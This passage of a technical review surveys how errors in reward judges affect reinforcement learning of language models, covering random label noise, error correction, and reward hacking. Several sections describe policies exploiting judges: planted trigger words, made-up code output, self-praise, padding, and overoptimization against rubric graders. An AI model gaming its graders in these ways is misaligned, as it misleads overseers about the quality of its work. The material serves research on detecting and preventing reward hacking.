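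Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, argued that flipping the verdicts on single responses would only slow training, so they flipped the verdicts on all of a question's responses together. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems, without a drift penalty. With 40 percent of questions flipped, which is a J of 0.2, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5 percent to a peak of 72.0 percent, compared with 75.9 percent with true verdicts. With 50 percent flipped, training failed, as the theory predicts.

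Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero accuracy at a 30 percent flip rate, even though J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning ability from pretraining. A weak policy should learn more slowly from noisy verdicts because it writes few good responses, but the theory doesn't predict that it will collapse. J alone is therefore not enough to predict how much random error a particular policy can tolerate.

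### Many noisy labels in one response

Those flips hit unit tests or whole responses. With labels on sentences, the effect also depends on how training combines them.

Averaging the labels across sentences helps if the errors are independent. Suppose one ten-sentence biography has nine true sentences and another has seven, and the judge has our usual error rates of 20 and 10 percent. The better biography gets the higher average label about 83 percent of the time, counting ties as half. If each biography has forty sentences, with the same proportions true, this rises to about 97 percent.

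Requiring every sentence to pass has the opposite effect. Compare a fully correct response of $n$ sentences with one that has a single false sentence. The chance that the first passes minus the chance that the second passes is

$$(1-b)^n - a(1-b)^{n-1} = J\,(1-b)^{n-1}$$

For twenty sentences, this lowers an effective J of 0.7 to about 0.09. The order is still right, but hardly any signal is left.

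Summing the labels can change which policy is optimal, even when errors are purely random, because the constant $a$ cancels only when competing responses have the same number of labels. If each passed sentence gets 1 and each failed one gets 0, a false sentence gets 0 from a perfect judge but 0.2 on average from ours, so the policy can raise its reward by padding a biography with false sentences. Scoring failed sentences −1 instead fixes this case, because a false sentence then gets −0.6 on average.

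If each label affects only its own sentence, label errors don't average out within a response. They can only average out across training, as the policy writes many similar sentences and the judge labels most of them correctly. An error on a date that appears only once in the training data can't average out this way, though a single wrong label is unlikely to change the policy much.

Correlated errors limit what averaging can do. If any two labels' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ labels are as informative as

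$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten labels are worth 2.7 independent labels and a hundred are worth 3.3. A judge that misreads the opening of a biography and then doubts everything after it will make errors of this kind.

A judge's errors do less damage when competing responses share them. If the judge has a poor reference document on Lovelace, it may mark down every biography of her by a similar amount, and comparing the biographies within the group removes most of the error. If it misreads only one biography, that biography scores too low relative to the others, and labelling more of its sentences doesn't help. Errors do cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of it.

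In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, flipping the results of a program's three tests separately was no less harmful overall than flipping them together, although averaging should have made the separate errors smaller. GRPO may have undone this benefit because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all the programs are equally good, their rewards differ only because of errors, and the division scales even small differences up to the size of large ones. More labels per response help when the responses differ in quality.

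### How well a judge's accuracy predicts the result

Accuracy is easier to report than J, but the two can differ widely. If 90 percent of responses are bad, a judge that rejects every response is 90 percent accurate but has a J of 0. A language model that looks like a reasonable judge can also have a low J. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues found that a model verifier accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones, which gives a J of 0.50. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of correct ones, for a J of 0.90.

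The survey also reports results from VerifyBench (Yan and colleagues, 2026), in which judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made the policy worse, while those that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. Random errors shouldn't produce this threshold. If an 81 percent accurate judge errs equally often on good and bad responses, J is 0.62 and the policy should improve. The harm suggests that the errors followed patterns or that J was much lower than the overall accuracy implies.

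The threshold also doesn't hold everywhere. Wu and colleagues' factuality judge agreed with people on only 78 percent of sentences, and their policy still became more factual. Lv and colleagues trained three helpfulness judges with accuracies of 85, 75 and 65 percent and used each to train a policy. In comparisons by GPT-4o, the 85 percent judge's policy had a win rate only 4 percentage points above its loss rate against the 75 percent judge's policy, but 25 points above it against the 65 percent judge's policy.

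Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. A policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.704, and then its real score fell while the judge's score kept rising. Both judges passed more than 90 percent of the tests that the programs would pass, but the smaller one also passed more of the tests that they would fail. Each judge had only one run and graded a different policy's programs, so the comparison doesn't show which judge property mattered.

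A policy can also learn slowly from a judge that ranks every response correctly. Suppose one judge scores the biography that says London at 0.51 and the one that says Paris at 0.50. Another judge scores them 0.9 and 0.1 but gets some other pairs wrong. The first judge is more accurate, but a difference of 0.01 gives ordinary policy gradient training very little signal.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Reward variance measures how widely a judge's scores vary across the responses that the policy is likely to write. The minimum time needed to raise quality by a given amount is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes that minimum ten times longer. A judge may separate one policy's responses well and give another policy's responses nearly identical scores,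 so no judge is best for all policies.

GRPO would enlarge the 0.01 difference when it divides by the standard deviation, but it would also enlarge any noise in the scores. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions held in experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, including with GRPO. Sometimes a judge with higher variance produced a better policy than the true reward did.

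Low score variance may have contributed to the failure of Lv and colleagues' weakest judge. That judge was rarely confident, so its scores had a variance of 0.067, compared with 0.194 for the best judge. It was also much less accurate than the best judge, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Correcting for known error rates

If we know the rates $a$ and $b$, we can reverse the formula for the expected reward:

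$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - a}{J}$$

With error rates of 20 and 10 percent, the correction changes a pass to 1.14 and a fail to −0.29. A good response then receives 1 on average and a bad one 0, as with a perfect judge. For sentence labels, the correction also removes the reward for padding, since a false sentence now receives 0 on average.

The correction makes rewards right on average, but it doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong. Dividing by a small J also magnifies random variation. When J is 0.1, one wrong verdict moves the corrected reward by 10. Because the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, GRPO's normalisation cancels it. Cai et al. and El Mansouri et al. therefore both apply their corrections after normalisation.

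Cai and colleagues also developed a version that needs only the false rejection rate. They estimate this rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10 percent of a rule-based checker's rejections. Gupta and Joshi report that this method raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers deliberately made the checker reject correct answers in certain formats. With real verifiers, the gains over the rule-based reward were 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated error rates from a labelled sample and improved mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points.

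Uncorrected errors can also damage abilities that training never targeted. In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

These corrections assume that the error rate is the same for every good response and the same for every bad one. When Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers, the correction based on false rejections failed even with the true error rates, because an average rate can't correct errors concentrated on particular questions.

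### Improvement from random rewards

Some policies improve even when J is 0. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random with equal probability. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Rewarding only responses that matched a known wrong answer added 24.1 points.

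These gains depended on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions were written after the Qwen model's training data was collected, rewards other than true answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Rahman and colleagues' coin-flip rewards, described earlier, didn't improve the same Qwen model.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a bias in clipping. With a typical clipping limit of 20 percent, one update can raise a token's probability from 0.1 to at most 0.12. A token at 0.9 can't rise by 20 percent, so clipping never limits its increase. As a result, random rewards can make the policy's most common behaviors more common. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing Python code that it doesn't run, and its answers with code were 60.9 percent accurate, compared with 28.0 percent for those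 without. During training on spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes this to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test questions. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each, while Llama3.1-8B could complete only 3.8 percent. On a new, uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation with a study of the model's layers, and argues that random rewards activate shortcuts to memorised answers.

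*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations. In its analysis, the clipping bias is too small to act as a learning signal, and clipping mainly makes the policy's choices less varied. It also finds gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the strength of the starting model.

The starting scores may be part of the problem. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that such studies often compare the trained model with a poorly evaluated baseline, and that a few worked examples in the prompt can give similar gains without training. Shao and colleagues themselves found that even an irrelevant prompt could greatly raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial score.

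The evidence of contamination is strong for MATH-500, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations, and the clipping effect could help a model retrieve memorised answers. Whichever explanation is right, an experiment with Qwen on MATH-500 can make a judge's labels look more useful than they are. When Lv and colleagues rewarded only phrases such as "First I need to", regardless of the answer, their Qwen policy reached 70.2 percent, 2 points below its peak with 40 percent of the verdicts flipped. The policy may appear to tolerate wrong verdicts largely because it had little to learn from the verdicts.

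Rad and colleagues' coding experiment is more convincing on this point because coin-flip verdicts added only 0.6 points, while verdicts with a J of 0.7 added 5.8.

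## Label errors that follow a pattern the policy can learn

Unlike the rate of random errors, the rate of patterned errors depends on what the policy writes. Suppose a judge fails 5 percent of true sentences and passes 5 percent of false ones, except that it passes 95 percent of false sentences that cite an invented book. If a tenth of the policy's false sentences are of this kind, the overall false acceptance rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 95, or 14 percent, and J is 0.81. Once all the policy's false sentences cite invented books, the same judge has a false acceptance rate of 95 percent, and J is 0.

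The judge rarely accepts ordinary falsehoods, so training removes them, but a sentence with an invented book receives the same reward as a true one. In a simple model of training, sentences with equal rewards keep their relative frequencies. A policy that starts with 50 percent true sentences, 45 percent ordinary falsehoods and 5 percent invented books ends with 91 percent true sentences and 9 percent invented books. On a harder topic, where it starts with 10, 81 and 9 percent, it ends with 53 percent true sentences and 47 percent invented books.

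The policy can learn to exploit this kind of error if it can produce the trigger, here the invented book, often enough for training to reinforce that behavior.

### A trigger planted in an arithmetic checker

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors that followed a pattern to an otherwise perfect checker, which judged each response as a whole. They trained the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for 500 updates with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and the researchers tracked the policies' true accuracy throughout.

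| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

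With the "python" trigger, the policy wrote Python code, which it couldn't run, and made up the output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it gave −33.054. With the other trigger, it opened with "Certainly" and then mostly calculated correctly. Once nearly every response contains "Certainly", all the rewards are equal, the advantages are zero, and the policy stops learning arithmetic.

The plateau at 64.3 percent may make the faulty checker look more useful than it was, because some of the apparent progress could be greater consistency. Untrained Qwen already scored 53.3 percent at a lower sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its likelier tokens more often.

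A policy can learn to avoid false rejections, though it can't exploit them. When the checker marked every correct answer written in English as wrong, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

A policy can turn out worse when the checker accepts fewer wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, so that it accepted them only above the correct answer or only below it. The resulting policies were worse, especially OLMo, probably because training now pushed all their answers in one direction.

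### Which triggers take hold

To explain why "python" was so much worse than "Certainly", Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that a perfect checker would have given the responses containing the trigger. A positive value means those responses are, on average, better than the policy's other responses.

They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Every phrase already appeared in 5 to 15 percent of the untrained model's responses. Four of them show the range of outcomes:

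| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

"Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat those instructions over and over without answering. "To the result" appears in ordinary working ("add 776.7711 to the result"), so the policy could use it and still get sums right. The policy stopped using "Let me verify", probably because it learned from its correct answers, which seldom contained the phrase, before it had used the phrase often enough to be rewarded for it.

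Gupta and Joshi summarise these results with the rule that the drop in accuracy follows the trigger's conditional advantage times its initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues name the same two factors but don't multiply them. The product doesn't rank these four phrases correctly. It is about +0.011 for "add the first" and −0.008 for "let me verify", yet "add the first" lowered accuracy by about 20 points and "let me verify" did almost no harm. The results better fit a looser description, in which a common trigger spreads whatever its conditional advantage and a rare one spreads only if it tends to accompany right answers. Once a trigger has spread, accuracy stalls if the trigger goes with good work and collapses if it goes with bad work.

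A trigger also has to work reliably. When "python" earned a false pass only half the time, the policies didn't exploit it and learned arithmetic almost as well as with a perfect checker. At that rate, a wrong answer containing the trigger earns 0.5 on average, which is less than the policy earns by doing the arithmetic once it is right more than half the time. When the trigger worked 80 percent of the time, the Qwen policy began to collapse, recovered after about 100 updates and ended below its usual accuracy, as this reasoning would suggest.

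Whether an error is exploitable depends on the policy as well as the judge. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the trigger had no effect. But accepting near misses made its accuracy collapse at every tolerance except the strictest, whereas the two base models had only stalled. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already produce nearly correct answers and so had little to gain from improving.

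In these experiments, one word was enough to make the judge approve a response regardless of what else it contained. If a judge labelled each sentence and each label affected only its own sentence, the trigger word would hide only the errors in that sentence, and the policy would have to repeat it to hide errors elsewhere. But each response would give the policy many more chances to discover the trigger.

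### What occasional true labels repair

Egashira and colleagues also switched to the perfect checker at regular intervals. When they used it for one update in ten, training that had plateaued was only delayed. With "python", the policy still collapsed on that schedule, and it avoided collapse only when they used the perfect checker for every second update.

In most cases the policies kept the trigger even then, but combined it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker passes all such responses, so its verdicts give them zero advantage. The policy therefore learns only from the updates with true labels, and the remaining errors become harmless.

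Some outside check seems unavoidable. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show that the information available during training is in general not enough to identify which accepted responses are wrong, or to guarantee a way to reduce them without also losing correct ones. They propose auditing some responses for correctness and adding a correction based on the results. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the judge's reward, it makes accepted errors rarer and correct responses more common. In their experiments, which included a language model, auditing only some of the responses achieved both.

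### Biases planted in a rubric judge

Most of the biases that language models show as judges are subtler than a magic word. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted four subtler biases. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, one of instructions to follow and one of health questions. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each response from 0 to 1 against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The same larger model, with a different prompt, added 0.5 to the score if the response had the feature that the planted bias favored.

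The researchers dated each exploit to the update at which the bonus had clearly inflated the rewards and the feature had become common among the top-scoring responses. The policy exploited six of the eight biases:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Following instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly or reassuring phrases | never | 68 |
| Particular words, such as "empower" or "feel free" | 116 | 91 |
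| A fixed structure for the response | 301 | never |
| Praise for the response itself | 478 | 460 |

As in the arithmetic experiments, the policy found a feature sooner if that feature tended to accompany good work. In the first 60 updates, the odds of self-praise were only about half as high for good responses as for others. For the features that the policy exploited within 120 updates, the odds were roughly equal for good responses and others. The order of discovery matches these odds within each dataset, but three exploited biases per dataset is a small sample.

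The two biases that the policy did not exploit in these runs involved features that were rare for the task, such as a warm closing in a response to a formatting instruction. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy would have found them with longer training.

Most exploits spread quickly once the policy discovered them. The fixed structure spread more slowly, probably because Qwen3-4B could not produce it reliably. When asked directly, the model produced it in only 66 percent of attempts, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features. A larger bonus made the policy discover a bias sooner but did not make the fixed structure spread faster.

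Of the three biases the policy exploited, self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. Training with the unbiased judge raised the score on health questions from 42.8 to 47.4. When the judge gave a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. It ended slightly above its starting point with the other two bonuses, at 44.4 for wording and 43.2 for tone. Self-praise also gave the worst result of the three on following instructions. A trial run of 200 updates would not have revealed the self-praise exploit on either dataset.

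Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for exploits. The agent was given the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It found all six exploits and dated them to within 20 updates on average. This doesn't conflict with the result of Moya and colleagues, because the agent already had knowledge of what a good response looks like. Every run contained an exploit, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

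A policy can also learn to exploit biases that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94 percent of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct solution. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly because the policy had learned to submit empty responses. Retraining that judge on the triggers already found cut its false acceptances from an average of 655 per run to 42. A new search still found triggers that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9 to 31 percent of the time. These may be too unreliable for a policy to exploit, judging by the "python" trigger that worked half the time, but that would depend on how often the policy can get the reward with correct solutions.

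### Labels that are wrong in the model's own way

Some label errors follow a pattern without giving the policy one trick that works on every question. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced the reference answers to math problems with wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had produced, then trained the same model with GRPO, rewarding it for matching those answers.

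Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references rose. Averaged over five tests, it was 1.5 points lower than with correct references when 10 percent were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all were. Even the policy trained entirely on wrong references beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but it scored up to 6.1 points lower when each had several. Training had made it more consistent and narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

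The policy's average reward was 149 percent higher with wrong references than with correct ones, because it already favoured the wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi nevertheless class these false rewards as errors that the policy can't exploit. That is fair only in the sense that each wrong answer earns a false reward on one question, so the policy can't learn a single behaviour that earns them on every question.

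J is a poor predictor of the policy's performance here. When every reference was wrong, the policy did about as well as, or somewhat worse than, one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. Going by J, it should have ended up worse than it began, because every right answer fails and some wrong ones pass, which puts J below zero. References that were random whole numbers did much more harm and left the policy 7 to 28 points below the untrained model, possibly because a policy can match a random number only by guessing.

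These results also change how to interpret the large gains that Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* from training on wrong answers. Zhu and Kang started from the same dataset, found that 16.4 percent of its supposedly wrong answers were right, and removed those before running their own experiments.

Human mistakes in training data can also lower a model's accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries, and corrected 62 percent of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected examples than on the originals.

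A judge from the same family as the policy could easily share the policy's errors and label them correct. If both models have learned the false claim that Ada Lovelace died in Paris, the policy will often write it and the judge will label it correct every time. With sentence labels, training would reinforce this error without necessarily affecting other biographies.

### Unit tests that accept wrong programs

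Wrong references cause a grader to reject correct answers as well as accept wrong ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that mostly consist of accepting wrong answers. MBPP, a common set of Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them all. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on 250 of these problems, using either the original tests or about 100 extra tests per problem as the reward.

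The policy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the other policy but did only 0.20 points worse on new problems. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true gap on new problems could be up to 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests didn't grow over 400 updates, or over 800 updates with two other small models, though a modest rise for one of those two could have gone undetected.

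Zhang inspected all 2,821 suspect programs from the Qwen runs. Just under half were wrong, and the rest had failed because of problems such as faulty extra tests or time limits. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. The 55 programs in the largest group of wrong programs were all different, so the policy hadn't learned to repeat a single trick.

The opening example with invented books suggests why the damage was so small. A wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so training doesn't favour it where the policy produces both. But training did push towards errors in groups where every passing program was wrong, which made up 12 to 14 percent of groups with at least one pass.

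These errors were also easy to find before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and flagged problems on which some programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the flagged problems, 46 percent of the programs rewarded during training failed the extra tests, compared with 2 percent on the other problems. Repairing the tests for 18 problems would remove about half of the suspect rewards.

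This is only partly reassuring, because both policies improved by less than 3 points on new MBPP problems. The faulty tests therefore had little learning to disrupt. A model that is larger or trained for longer might learn to exploit the errors in the tests.

### How general is the pattern?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. Structure determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, with the rate affecting how much is lost within that outcome. The arithmetic experiments strongly support this. Passing half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while passing only those that contained a particular word lowered it by 85.

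The error rate still matters. When the checker randomly marked half of OLMo's correct answers wrong, final accuracy was about 13 points lower than with a perfect checker after the same number of updates.

The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Most tasks are mathematical, and few policies have more than 32 billion parameters. Several central results come from a single run or one pairing of policy and judge.

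The reliance on Qwen could well skew the results, because models differ in how readily they exploit errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2 percent of which cheated by exploiting the checker. Two models, both Qwen, then began to cheat within 100 updates of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all.

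## Judges that score open-ended answers criterion by criterion

Most of the tasks so far had a right answer that a program could check. A request for medical advice doesn't, so developers often write a rubric for each question and have a language model grade every criterion. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that pass:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge passes it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a rubric for the Lovelace biography gives 5 points for describing her notes on the Analytical Engine, 3 for saying that she died in London and 2 for clear language. The biography with "Paris" should earn 0.7, but it earns 1 if the judge wrongly passes the criterion about London.

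Some rubrics also list faults, and a response earns points by avoiding them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes an alternative in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one overall score.

### How criteria differ from segments

A verdict on a criterion is narrow, like a sentence label, and each response gets several, but the verdict isn't tied to particular words. When the reward is the weighted sum of the verdicts, GRPO gives every token in the response, including "Paris", the same advantage. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate which tokens matter for each criterion, and *CoCA* (2026) divides each criterion's credit among the relevant tokens. Such methods could limit how many tokens a wrong verdict affects, although a wrong estimate of relevance would add its own error.

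Unlike a sentence label, a criterion can also require something that is missing from the response. Mask-DPO's policy could raise its score by leaving facts out, whereas a policy trained on a rubric has more incentive to include too much. It can't gain by splitting or merging its labels, as the policies trained on reasoning steps did, because the rubric fixes the number of labels.

Many criteria recur across questions. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "well-organized", which a policy could satisfy by opening every answer with a tidy summary, whatever the content. A judge's mistake about a recurring criterion can therefore affect training thousands of times.

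### Wrong verdicts

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

| Training judge | False acceptances, share of all verdicts | False rejections, share of all verdicts | Wrong share of newly passed criteria |
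|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 10.3% | 6.8% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong, medical | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The error figures are shares of all verdicts on the untrained policy's answers, so J can't be calculated from them directly. The panel found that the untrained policy met roughly 30 percent of the criteria. That would give the weak medical judge a false acceptance rate of about 15 percent, a false rejection rate of about 23 percent and a J of 0.62. J would be about 0.57 for the weak science judge and 0.83 for the strong judge in both subjects. If the errors were random, even the policy trained with the weak judge should have kept improving, only more slowly.

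Mahmoud and colleagues checked the policy every 25 updates. Each time, they took the criteria that the training judge passed now but hadn't passed at the previous check, and measured what share of the points for these criteria was false credit, meaning that all three panel members rejected the criterion. With the weak medical judge, this share rose to about two thirds by the end of training. It rose similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

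The starting figure of 39 percent does not by itself indicate exploitation. If the untrained policy met 30 percent of the criteria, about 31 percent of the weak judge's passes were already wrong before training. The later rise could also be partly due to fewer real gains, since borderline verdicts keep flipping after a policy stops improving.

But the policy trained with the weak judge did get worse in the second half of training. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 updates, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. It still finished above its starting score, but below the 0.316 reached by the policy trained with the strong judge.

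Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain all 53,447 wrong passes, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. In 36 percent of cases, the judge passed a criterion with several requirements although the response met only some of them. In 35 percent, it credited something that the response never stated, which *MetaRubric* (2026) calls "vacuous credit". In the remaining 29 percent, it accepted a related or vaguer claim. An example would be passing "says that she died in London" because the biography mentions her death.

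The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each error type were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed with training. The policy produced more and more of the near misses that these judges tend to pass anyway. It apparently found no single trick comparable to exploiting a planted bias, as Wang and colleagues' policies did.

### Wrong criteria

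If the rubric only requires the biography to say where Lovelace died, the judge is correct to pass "Paris", and a more accurate judge would pass it too.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this problem by having the panel compare the untrained policy with the one trained on the strong judge's medical verdicts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 percent without it. Individually, the three models preferred the untrained policy on 68 to 73 percent of prompts without the rubric. The same models judged with and without the rubric, so their ability to assess medical answers can't explain the reversal.

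| Panel's rating without the rubric, from 1 to 7 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style. Less than 9 percent rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent. The share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that it's easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could mislead, though they stress that their evidence is correlational.

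The judges without the rubric were also given criteria. Their instructions told them to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. A reader who wants thoroughness might weigh these criteria differently. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a difference in preference, because that reader would also want accurate medical advice.

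Comparing the two training judges gives a rough idea of how much harm came from wrong verdicts. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality on medical questions fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Better verdicts therefore removed more than half of the decline. The remaining decline could come from the criteria, the strong judge's errors or both.

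Other experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey varied the rubric. A policy trained with rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 when the rubrics were written with one. Reversing the criteria cut another policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out did only gradual damage. Gupta and Joshi liken reversed rubrics to a judge with a negative J and incomplete ones to a judge with a small positive J.

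### Measuring a judge with a better judge

The panel adapts a design from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which was introduced because human ratings were too expensive to collect throughout training. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" judge that compared pairs of whole responses. They trained smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then trained a policy against a small judge and tracked the policy's quality with the gold judge. The gold judge is right by definition in this setup, so any disagreement between the two judges is the small judge's error.

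The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small judge's score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of a standard measure of how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 2, the peak comes at a $d$ of about 2.7, and if it is 3, at about 7.4. Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$, so their policies could go further before getting worse. A penalty on drift brought no such benefit and acted like stopping early.

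The decline in this curve suggests that at least some of the small judge's errors follow a pattern. Gao and colleagues prove that if the small judge's score were the gold score plus independent noise of an ordinary kind, the gold score could never fall as the small judge's score rose. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since derived a law that also accounts for how much preference data the small judge was trained on, and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge.

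Yang and colleagues found the same rise and fall with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. On hard HealthBench questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent near update 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. If the gold judge were too strict by the same amount throughout training, its scores would all be lower, but they wouldn't decline after the peak. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the gold judge's errors could still have changed as the policy changed.

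Their remedy leaves a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria out of the reward at each update, so that no criterion counts every time. On science questions, scores then fell 16 to 18 points from their peak, instead of 21.5. The peaks changed little, so stopping ordinary training at its peak would have produced a better policy than training to the end with this remedy.

Finding the peak normally takes a gold judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues devised a signal that needs no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the signal is how much less likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this difference reached its minimum within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score. The answers written with the rubric were also far better. On medical questions, the panel gave them 0.75 before any training, while answers written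 without the rubric never scored above 0.38 during training with the weak judge.

### A policy that deceives the gold judge

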